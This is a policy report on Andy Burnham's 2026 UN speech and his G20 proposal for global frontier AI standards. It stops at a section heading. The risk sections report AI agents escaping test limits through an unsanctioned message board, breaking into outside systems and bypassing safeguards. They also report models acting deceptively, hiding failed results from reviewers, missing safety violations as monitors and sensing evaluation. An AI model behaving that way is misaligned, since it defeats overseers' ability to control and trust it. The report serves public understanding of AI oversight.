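# Andy Burnham's September 2026 UN speech and Britain's push for global AI standards

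## Background: a new prime minister, frontier AI and the G20 presidency

Andy Burnham became prime minister of the United Kingdom on 20 July 2026. On 22 September, in his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly, he said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a forum of large economies, to seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, the most capable AI models. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reported that the pledge reflected a belief that governments, rather than technology companies, must take the biggest decisions about AI. On 30 November, Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact, an agreement for the G20 to adopt, and told a committee of MPs that countries should rally behind one core principle, which *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) gives as "humans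 must always retain control over AI systems".

### From Manchester to Downing Street

Burnham belongs to the centre-left Labour Party and held cabinet posts long before 2026. He served as culture secretary and then health secretary and, once Labour went into opposition, spoke for the party on education, health and home affairs in turn (Ball, 2026, *How Will Andy Burnham Handle Tech Policy as UK Prime Minister?*). He later left Parliament and spent most of a decade as mayor of Greater Manchester, where he worked mainly on transport and housing.

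By convention a prime minister sits in the House of Commons, and Burnham returned there only on 19 June 2026, when he won a by-election in Makerfield. Three days later Keir Starmer, Labour's prime minister since 2024, announced that he would resign. His party forced him out after a run of missteps, according to *Andy Burnham accuses UK of taking wrong turns since the 1980s* (Lawless, 2026). Burnham was the only candidate to replace him and had nominations from 379 of Labour's 403 MPs. He became party leader on 17 July and prime minister the following Monday, when King Charles III asked him to form a government.

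A governing party in Britain can change its leader without calling a general election, and the next election need not come before 2029. Burnham therefore became prime minister without having to present a programme to Labour's members or the country, which is one reason his views on AI were hard to determine.

### What he had said about AI

Ball thought Burnham "something of a blank slate" on technology policy. On AI, Ball found only that, as mayor, Burnham had supported an effort to encourage its responsible use in Greater Manchester. Most of the other clues came from related subjects. In opposition, Burnham had attacked a surveillance bill under which the state would capture records of every citizen's internet use. Asked in 2025 about Starmer's plan for compulsory digital identity, he answered "not now". He also wanted tighter limits on teenagers' use of social media because he thought it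 was damaging their mental health. These remarks suggest he is willing to restrict a technology once he can see it hurting people, though none of them concerns advanced AI.

For *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe asked people in Burnham's circle about AI shortly before the handover and got a blunter answer, that it was "not a priority". The team was paying attention to the technology, but as something to fit into its existing plans for decentralisation and public services. It hoped that AI would improve those services and that the economic gains would reach places outside London. It also wanted to reduce Britain's dependence on the United States, but had not yet defined how. Manthorpe's list of the team's aims does not mention the dangers of the most advanced models, though he did ask whether AI could remain such a low priority after "an AI shock".

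Burnham's public statements over the next six weeks fit that description. On his first day, in *‘Circuit breaker for Britain’* (2026), he promised more council homes, stronger public control of essential services and an end to rough sleeping, but did not mention AI. On 1 September he told MPs at length about the direction in which he would lead the country. The published text, Burnham's *PM statement to the House of Commons* (2026), covers buses, water companies, prison places and devolution to Cornwall, but not AI. The House of Lords Library (2026) sorted the new government's announcements under ten subject headings for a debate that week, and none was technology.

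Burnham touched on AI in August, as a matter of fairness at work. HR Grapevine's *Andy Burnham urges employers to rethink virtual interviews & AI screening* (2026) covers a podcast in which he argued that hiring practices adopted after the pandemic were not necessarily making recruitment fairer, amid concern that young candidates struggle to show their personality through a screen. His UN speech about seven weeks later was on a very different subject.

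His appointments and his reorganisation of Whitehall are better evidence that AI had some importance in the new government. In his first week he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government had created three years earlier, and divided its work among other departments. The government's fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, lists AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and the AI Security Institute as moving to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. A new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet would also contain an AI Taskforce, supported by a prime ministerial adviser on AI.

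Burnham kept and promoted Kanishka Narayan, who had held the AI brief as a junior minister since September 2025. Narayan became the first British AI minister to attend Cabinet, according to Stanciuc's *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026), although he is not a full cabinet minister. His early statements were sharper than anything Burnham had said. Hyphen's *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities* (2026) reports that he told the *Financial Times* the government rejected "tech boosterism" and would regulate to address "material risks" to jobs and national security. He also warned that countries had only "a narrow window" to shape AI before it shaped them.

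Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, questioned whether the reorganisation had raised the status of AI policy. He noted that the culture department would now run the government's AI incubator, while the business department would oversee AI adoption and emerging technologies. He could not tell how much of this Narayan would direct from day to day, and he thought Burnham might have spread AI policy too thinly for anyone to take charge of it. The criticism is fair for domestic policy, where a company or a council may now have to deal with several departments. It is weaker for diplomacy, because the parts of government that matter most to an international agreement on frontier AI ended up close to the prime minister.

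### Frontier AI and the AI Security Institute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, summarising a contract or planning an experiment, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. The definition sets no fixed level of ability, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is, and any standard for frontier AI has to keep up with a changing group of models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) defines the term similarly, as "the most advanced AI models currently available". The word "available" could seem to exclude models that a company has built but not yet released, which are the subject of much of the policy debate.

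Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) observe in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that a handful of companies in the United States and China do most advanced AI development. Burnham is therefore proposing standards for a technology made mostly by foreign companies.

Britain does have the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI models and tests them before release for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Sunak announced it in autumn 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Singer compare its testing to crash-testing a car or trialling a new drug. The timing is similar, but the comparison is misleading about the law, because a manufacturer must satisfy a regulator before selling a car or a medicine, while AISI's access to unreleased models began as a voluntary undertaking.

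The companies made that commitment in November 2023, when OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Inflection AI agreed to "deepen access" to their frontier models. In practice, developers let the institute's researchers work with models before release. In 2026 AISI was the only body outside the United States to receive early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed governments. The purpose was to find vulnerabilities before anyone deployed the models in critical infrastructure. British ministers also have reason to value this access as a diplomatic asset, but it depends on the goodwill of foreign companies.

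AISI also advises the prime minister directly. In the committee session of 30 November, Burnham read aloud from a letter the institute had sent him the day before and said he would make it public that afternoon (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

### The G20 presidency

The G20 brings together 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. Its members include the United States and China, as well as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and others that will use frontier models without building many of them. It began as a meeting of finance ministers and has held leaders' summits since 2008. The presidency passes to a different member each year. Because the G20 has no permanent secretariat, the president has considerable influence, setting the agenda, chairing the meetings and hosting the leaders' summit. The president cannot impose an outcome, since the group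 works by consensus and makes no binding law. The United States holds the presidency in 2026, closing its term with a summit in Miami in December, and Britain holds it in 2027.

### Bletchley and the International AI Safety Report

Britain had tried to lead on this subject once before. In November 2023 Sunak hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the country house near London where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Politicians, researchers and company executives spent two days discussing the risks of frontier AI, which some scientists already feared could threaten humanity's existence.

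The best-known result was the Bletchley Declaration. Kinnard (2023) reported in *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* that 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed up to work towards "shared agreement and responsibility" about the risks. They also agreed to meet again in South Korea and France over the following year. The declaration created no binding rules. Sunak had not sought any, and argued that governments should understand AI properly before hurrying to regulate it. Kinnard called the summit's achievements "arguably modest".

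The agreement on testing came out of the second day, which the British government had reserved for a small group of countries "with shared values". Those governments and the leading companies agreed to work together on checking the safety of models before release. China did not attend that day, and the text it did sign committed its signatories to very little. A "single set" of standards, of the kind Burnham proposed three years later, would have to contain practical commitments like those on testing and include all the countries that signed that text, China among them.

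Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, announced an American AI safety institute that would draw up standards for testing models and work with the British one. She also argued that governments should act on "the full spectrum" of AI's risks, whereas Sunak had concentrated on the most extreme. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the summit that the gap between AI and its governance was "wide and growing".

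Sunak's last announcement was of an expert panel modelled on the UN's climate science panel. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped pioneer modern AI, agreed to chair its first report on the state of the science. The work became the International AI Safety Report. According to Cavanaugh and Singer, AISI convenes the effort, more than 100 experts contribute, and a panel nominated by over thirty governments advises them. The report gives governments that disagree about regulation a common account of the evidence. The report and the institute, which produce knowledge but place no obligations on developers, have probably lasted best of everything that began at Bletchley.

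### The UN in September 2026

By the time Burnham spoke in New York, AI had become a common subject for heads of government. The UN General Assembly opens its session each September with a high-level week, when national leaders speak in the general debate. Closing the 2026 debate on 28 September, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five in 2022. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026), which reproduces the UN's summary, puts the number of speakers at 194, so about two in three raised it. More of them discussed AI than climate change or human rights.

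Starting the comparison in 2022 slightly exaggerates the change, because leaders gave that year's speeches two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people outside the field had used a chatbot of that kind. The count also includes any mention of AI, whether a leader was asking for controls on frontier models or for a fairer share of the benefits. Rahman heard several concerns, including control, accountability and equitable access, and he warned against a new divide in which a few countries and companies control the technology.

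Days before the session, Guterres named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. On 22 September, the day of Burnham's speech, he called for work towards a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework with independent oversight (People's Daily Online, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The next day France, as president of the Security Council, convened the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The meeting followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. The United States and China took opposing positions on how far international governance should go.

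The Center on International Cooperation saw several diplomatic efforts on AI under way that week: like-minded countries were forming coalitions, the United States and China had a narrow deal on AI incidents, and the UN was building processes open to every member. Burnham added another by choosing the G20, which is far smaller than the General Assembly and, unlike a coalition of like-minded countries, already includes both the United States and China.

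## What Burnham said on 22 September and how the argument runs

Burnham argued for global AI standards twice within about a day, first to reporters in New York and then to the General Assembly. He was more personal with the reporters, telling them that his own view of AI had changed.

### The briefing on the eve of the speech

Burnham said that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him think again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, relays Politico Europe's paraphrase of the remark and does not say who warned him or what view he gave up. Two months earlier, people in his circle had told Manthorpe that AI was "not a priority", so something had evidently changed. The summer's break-ins by AI agents happened in between and are a plausible cause, though Stanciuc does not report that Burnham mentioned them.

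He added that he did not want to become a "doom-monger" and would look for a middle ground between the benefits of AI and its dangers. His tone was probably mild partly because he was to meet Donald Trump the next day for the first time as prime minister, and Trump had called warnings of an existential threat from AI a "HOAX". Burnham meant to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach, and pointed out that Trump had himself acknowledged some of the risks. ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026) previewed the visit in similar terms.

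Burnham also gave the reporters a first version of his claim about Britain's role, saying the country was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its relationships with the EU, the US and China. He said its expertise, including that of the AI Security Institute, could help it act as an "honest broker".

Narayan, the AI minister, travelled with Burnham, and Downing Street said AI would play a dominant part in his meetings that week. But Burnham told the travelling press that his "main priority" was a ten-year plan to make life more affordable, according to Hits Radio's *Andy Burnham to tell United Nations*.

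### Where AI came in the speech

The speech covered several subjects besides AI. In *PM speech at UNGA* (Burnham, 2026), the transcript Downing Street published the next morning, Burnham began with the ten years since the Brexit referendum and said that "Britain is back". He then said that Russian agencies had forged the branding of 28 British organisations, and that Britain had evidence they tried to interfere in the 2019 general election. He put the Kremlin's spending on manipulating information at about £1.3 billion a year, and asked his security chiefs to begin work on a National Centre for Information Defence to "detect, attribute and disrupt" such attacks by hostile states. According to *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026), a news summary based on government material, he also promised Ukraine help in protecting its skies and its heat and power plants before winter, urged Russia to accept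 a ceasefire, and listed steps he had taken against illegal Israeli settlements, including a ban on trade in their goods.

Burnham first mentioned AI when discussing the threat from Russia. After describing the disinformation, and cyber-attacks on British companies and institutions, he said that "we know that AI will multiply the threat". He did not elaborate, and moved on to national resilience.

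The main passage on AI came in a different part of the speech, about finding "new ways to bring countries together". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, by David Hughes and Becky Cahill, quotes it at length. Burnham listed Britain's ties around the world and said that "in a divided world, we have the ability to bring people together". He said Britain would "step into that role", starting with frontier AI, which he called "one of the most significant challenges and opportunities of our age".

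He therefore introduced frontier AI as the first job for British diplomacy before saying why it was dangerous. That first job had to address a large problem that many countries shared. Pandemics, which he had mentioned moments earlier, would also have qualified.

### The AI passage in order

Burnham began with the benefits of AI. He said it was already speeding up cancer diagnosis in Britain and would be key to economic growth, education and security (Stan, 2026, *Burnham says the UK is building an AI defence partnership*).

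According to Stan, he then warned that AI would disrupt both work and everyday life, and would multiply risk. Hits Radio describes the disruption more narrowly, as affecting jobs. Both outlets are paraphrasing, but Stan's phrase "multiplier of risk" is probably close to what he said, because it closely resembles his earlier line about Russia.

Burnham then said, "We've all heard the warnings, which we must heed." He said he knew "how worried people are", and "so we have to rise to this moment". According to Hits Radio, he meant warnings from industry insiders that AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian news agency report, describes them in much the same way. Neither report quotes him saying this, and the sentences they do quote don't specify what the warnings were about or who gave them. The reporters' reading is reasonable, given what he had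 told them the day before. But saying that the warnings deserve attention commits a prime minister to less than saying that AI might end humanity.

He was plainer about who should be in charge, saying that "elected governments who serve working people" must take the "fundamental decisions on this technology", which he called "too important to be left to chance". "Working people" is a stock Labour Party phrase, and it ties the passage to his opening theme of bringing power closer to the public.

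The G20 plan followed from this. Britain would work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". These were meant to secure "the transparency and access we need to increase our preparedness", which concerns what governments can find out, and to make AI development safe, which concerns what companies do. Neither purpose has much to do with employment, so the standards he described would not address the job disruption he had just acknowledged.

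Burnham also said that the G20 plan would take in "welcome initiatives from others", and gave Norway's proposal as an example. Norway and Finland had launched this call for human control of AI the day before, with the support of more than 20 countries but not Britain. Treating it as a contribution to the G20 plan let Burnham welcome a text he had not signed. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister and chief secretary to Starmer, thought this was not enough. He called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and told reporters that Britain could sign and also offer to broker agreement with the United States on how to apply the text.

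Burnham made two further promises in the speech. The first was "a new AI defence partnership with the United States" to protect critical national infrastructure. Stan notes that he gave no further detail, but Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) names the partners as an AI taskforce in the British defence ministry and the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The second promise, as paraphrased in *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN*, was to bring forward new laws if protecting the British people required them. He set no test for deciding when they were required. AI companies still had reason to take the promise seriously, because British officials had already threatened to legislate if the companies did not give the country full visibility of new models.

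### Whether he said that AI could outpace regulation

Burnham said that AI would "multiply the threat" to national security from hostile states, which could use it to produce more disinformation and launch more cyber-attacks than they already do. That danger is different from loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Summing up his argument as a warning that AI could outpace regulation and heighten the risks to national security would obscure this difference.

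The point about regulation has much weaker support. It appears in none of the sentences that Hits Radio, Stan and Teknisk Ukeblad quote from the speech. Burnham implied something close to it, because a politician who does not want decisions "left to chance" presumably thinks that governments are not yet making them. The nearest wording comes from ten weeks later. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) summarised him as warning that AI development "could outpace human control". Those are the reporter's words, and they describe a worse problem than slow regulation. Laws often lag behind a technology and a parliament can catch up, but a new law may come too late if people lose control of the technology itself.

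### The argument in steps

Put in logical order, which is not quite the order of the speech, Burnham's argument runs as follows.

1. Frontier AI carries a serious risk as well as large benefits.
2. Elected governments must take the fundamental decisions about it.
3. One country's rules are not enough.
4. Britain can bring the other countries together.
5. The G20, under Britain's presidency, should therefore agree a single set of principles and standards.

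He did not state the third step. The other steps appear in the speech in some form, but he supported some far better than the rest.

Burnham relied on expert warnings to establish that the risk is serious. On Russia he gave a sum of money, a count of forged brands and a named election, but on AI he cited only "the warnings". Non-experts often have to rely on experts, and reasonably so, but this leaves his argument open to challenge from anyone who distrusts them. Trump had made that challenge a few hours earlier, when he said that the people predicting disaster from AI were the same ones who had predicted it from global warming (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Burnham's remark about how worried people are gives him a second, more modest argument, that a democratic government has some duty to respond to widespread fear, whether or not the fear turns out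 to be justified.

Burnham argued that elected governments should be in charge because the decisions are too important to leave to chance. "Chance" is a slightly odd word for the alternative, because AI companies make their decisions deliberately. He may have meant that each company is under pressure from its rivals, so nobody chose the overall pace of development. That would be a good argument, but he did not spell it out.

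The word "elected" causes more trouble. It works well in an argument against technology companies, which was how Koopman understood the pledge. But a G20 agreement also needs China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers do not hold power through competitive national elections. If only elected governments may make these decisions, it is hard to see on what basis China would take part. The Chinese government's ability to control Chinese developers is a practical reason to include it, but has nothing to do with democratic consent.

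The conclusion depends on the unstated step that one country's rules are not enough. If they were, Parliament could solve the problem by passing a law. Burnham came closest to defending this step with a general remark that countries are strongest when they "reach across borders to solve shared problems", and he gave the eradication of smallpox as one example. Smallpox suits the point because the virus could have spread again from any country that failed to eliminate it.

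Like smallpox, a frontier AI system that escapes control in one country could do harm in many others. Britain also has a particular reason to doubt that its own rules would be enough, because a British law would have only limited reach over American and Chinese developers. But this can also be an argument against the plan, because if two countries host nearly all the developers, rules in those two might provide most of the control, and the agreement of the other G20 members would mainly add legitimacy.

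Burnham gave the most support to the claim that Britain can bring countries together. He called it America's closest ally, said it had deep ties with the EU, and mentioned its work with China, India and Brazil. He also cited its membership of the Security Council, the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trade pact made up mainly of Pacific countries. The list shows that Britain can get a hearing almost anywhere, but not that anyone will change their position as a result. The quoted passages don't mention the AI Security Institute, which he had discussed with reporters the day before. The omission weakens his case, because the institute's early access to unreleased American models is much rarer than membership of any of those bodies.

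The list also omits Russia, a G20 member that Burnham had accused earlier in the speech of an "industrial-scale assault" on the information environment. The G20 works by consensus, so the plan he went on to announce would need Russia to agree, or at least not to object.

Even if all four steps are right, they do not fully support his conclusion. They support some kind of international agreement with Britain as a go-between. They do not show that the G20 is the right place for it, and the two models he cited, the end of smallpox and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, were both achieved through the UN. They also do not show that there should be a single set of standards. Governments could adopt separate but compatible rules, or a willing group could go first, as Norway and Finland were trying to do. There are reasons to prefer a single set, such as preventing companies from moving to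 wherever the rules are weakest, but the quoted passages do not include one. A single set is also the hardest option to achieve, given that the American president had rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI that same day.

### What he left undefined

Burnham did not say whom the standards would bind. His aim of making AI development safe suggests they would bind AI developers, but each G20 member would have to apply them to its own companies. He did not say whether members would have to do so through legislation, or how to decide which models count as frontier AI.

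How the standards would work is just as unclear, because he mentioned no tests, inspectors or penalties. Even the "we" in "the transparency and access we need" could mean two things. If he meant the British government, the standards would make more secure the access that its institute already has by voluntary agreement. If he meant governments in general, he was asking for far more, because American companies would have to open their models to many more states, possibly including China.

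The only date he gave was the year of the presidency, 2027. He didn't say when the standards would be drafted, agreed or take effect. Ten weeks later, he named November 2027 as his target for the G20 to adopt the Manchester Compact. The plan for the National Centre for Information Defence was more concrete, with a purpose and a group of officials under orders to begin work on the day of the speech.

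## The risk: what the warnings rested on

Burnham told the General Assembly that governments must heed the warnings about AI, but the people giving them had different dangers in mind. Some expected criminals and hostile states to use AI to carry out more attacks. Others feared loss of control, where the danger comes from the AI system itself. A third concern was that companies were handing the work of building new AI to their existing AI, which could bring both dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and the evidence for them varies widely in quality.

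Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, gave the starkest warning to reach the House of Commons that September. He put the chance that AI could end the human species within ten years at more than 10 per cent. This figure is one well-informed person's judgement, as there is no record of past extinctions from which to calculate it, and someone else with the same information might give a much lower one. Burnham then faced questions from MPs and acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. His phrase fits attacks by hostile states better than it fits extinction.

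### The break-ins of summer 2026

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step computer tasks with little supervision. In July 2026 several agents built by OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

This was public knowledge well before Burnham spoke. On 4 September, Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about it. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), described agents that had escaped their limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. She was working from public reports and did not claim to have investigated. As the General Assembly opened, the UN's Scientific Panel, an international group of AI experts, gave the same main facts in a brief on agents and misalignment, in which AI pursues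 something its developers did not intend. The Center on International Cooperation summarises the panel's account as describing a "swarm" of agents coordinating with each other.

This single incident proves that AI agents can get past the limits people set for them and break into an outside organisation. It does not show how often agents do this, because the rate also depends on how many agents ran without trouble. It also falls short of a full loss of control. The agents evaded their limits for a time, but Onwurah did not suggest that they had prevented anyone from shutting them down.

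*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. With four developers involved, it is hard to blame one company's carelessness. But testers usually ask the model to hack something, so some of these models may have been doing roughly what the testers wanted, though on the wrong systems.

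Britain's AI Security Institute also had an incident. In August, OpenAI explained that the institute had deliberately given agents internet access so they could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and had disabled the filters that look for hacking. Another tester, the private firm Irregular, had meant to keep models off the internet but misconfigured the test. The institute accepted that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". But in a statement quoted by CyberScoop, it also reported "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors" of a severity it "did not anticipate". This is weak evidence about the products the public uses, because the test conditions were unusual. It is better evidence about how well people can control AI models, because some of the world's most experienced testers misjudged what the models would do.

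The best support for Burnham's warning on 22 September came from OpenAI, which six days earlier had disclosed more cases of its models acting deceptively. There were six, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits Six More Instances of AI Models Acting Deceptively* (2026). OpenAI also wrote that it did not believe the industry had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. This admission is more persuasive than a general warning because OpenAI is competing with other AI companies and had a commercial reason not to make it.

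On 23 September, a day too late for the speech, the Australian prime minister disclosed in New York that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Governments now had an example involving one of their own systems. It is unclear how much harm the agent did, since "accessed" can mean anything from viewing a page to copying everything, and a statistical database may not identify any patient.

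In October, Anthropic reported that some of its agents had taken illegal actions exploiting flaws in government websites. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, describe the episode as having no obvious fix. By November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed cases of agents breaking out of test environments, accessing government systems and bypassing safeguards in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), and argued that such incidents had damaged trust in AI.

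### Attackers with AI

Burnham's statement that AI "will multiply the threat" from hostile states was a prediction. In September, expert opinion supported it better than the record of attacks did. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. The day before the speech, Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that attackers could use AI more freely than defenders could. But when Martin reported this warning on 22 September, he noted that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which software makers were issuing security fixes.

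On 24 November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Six days later Burnham told MPs that there had been more such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) also reports that he cited evidence that AI assisted an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Some of the increase could come from investigators getting better at recognising AI's involvement, but probably not all of it.

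The NCSC said attackers were working faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale, often with freely available hacking software and inexpensive AI models, but were not exploiting any new weaknesses. Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), similarly predicted that AI would increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without changing their goals. "Multiply" was therefore a good word for the effect. Much of the remedy is ordinary security, which a country can improve without waiting for the G20.

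The AI Security Institute's tests suggest that this may not remain true for long. The institute measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices that defenders recommend.

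On 1 December the institute published results for three OpenAI models. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

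GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The NCSC titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

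The test results are good evidence of what the models can do, but poor evidence that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a well-defended company. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. In a real company, defenders would have had about fifteen hours to notice a typical attack by GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute also ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off.

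Those safeguards will matter less if models without them catch up. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published, and modify it to remove its safeguards. In August the institute found such models about seven months behind the leading closed ones on its easier range, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, a downloadable model could beat it by about the middle of 2027, some months before the G20 summit at which Burnham wants his agreement. The gap may well be longer on a harder test, but the safeguards would still give only temporary protection if open models eventually caught up.

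The models attacked the network on the testers' instructions, so none of this is direct evidence of loss of control. It is still relevant to that risk, because a model that can break into a hardened network may also be harder to contain within one.

### AI that builds AI

AI companies already use their own systems for some of their research, including writing and running code, fixing research infrastructure and carrying out experiments. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* calls this AI R&D automation. Recursive self-improvement is the extreme version, in which AI builds more capable AI with little or no human involvement. This would create a feedback loop, with more capable AI doing more of the research that produces the next, still more capable AI. Progress would accelerate if each round of research took less time than the one before, but it could also slow down if, for instance,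 companies ran short of the computing power that experiments need.

Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that in June, three months before Burnham's speech, Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. On the day of the speech, *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026) included an OpenAI employee's account that the company had largely automated the training of new experimental models, although people still directed the experiments. Scribner added that the fear is of reaching recursive self-improvement without human control, and that reaching it would not be dangerous by itself.

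Experts disagreed about how far the process would go. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought some of them together at a workshop in July 2025, and the center's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind their disagreements. Much has changed since the workshop, but the disagreement is a reason to be cautious about anyone who gives a date.

The British government received its own experts' assessment ten weeks after the speech, in a letter from which Burnham read to MPs on 30 November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), the institute's chief executive and research director, told Burnham that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, reports that AI led 26 per cent of research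 and development work at Anthropic in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Faisal also reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

Both figures describe the weeks around Burnham's speech, so the change was already well under way when he gave it. Anthropic's figure is more informative. A rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is very fast, though people still led about three-quarters of the work, and the easiest tasks to hand over may have gone first. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI its researchers use and what that use is worth, not how much research they do. Neither figure shows how much faster new models are improving as a result. According to the *Technical primer*, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and those may be the hardest parts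 to automate.

De Zoete and Burnikell were just as concerned about control. They wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. Models do what people want most of the time, which is why businesses pay for them, but no developer can guarantee that they always will. De Zoete and Burnikell also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The techniques may still turn out to work, but a company that hands more of its research to AI is relying on them more heavily each month.

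The institute's evaluation of GPT-6.2 Astra illustrates the difficulty. Faisal reports that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19 per cent of them. That rose to 51 per cent when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. This weakens the case for having AI check other AI, at least with this model as the checker. In 85 per cent of runs, the model also suspected that it was being tested.

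That last figure bears on an argument an OpenAI researcher had made in September, in *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. He wrote that models were becoming so aware of their situation that researchers were losing the ability to learn how they behave when they believe nobody is watching. A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, but its good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. This is a problem for any international standard that relies on testing.

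De Zoete and Burnikell's overall conclusion was that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They prefaced it with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain", and Burnham read out that qualification too. He was less guarded in his own words, saying that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, and he proposed four guardrails for AI in response. The letter also went further than the AI Security Institute had gone in public seven weeks earlier. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) said that progress had outpaced "several practices" for managing risk, and that risks were now emerging during development itself. Risks during development are awkward for Britain, because a test just before release comes too late to catch harm that a model does inside the company building it.

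The institute can also judge only the models that companies let it see. According to AJ Bell, the *Financial Times* reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. With incomplete access, the institute may overestimate the danger as easily as underestimate it.

### The objection that the harm is hypothetical

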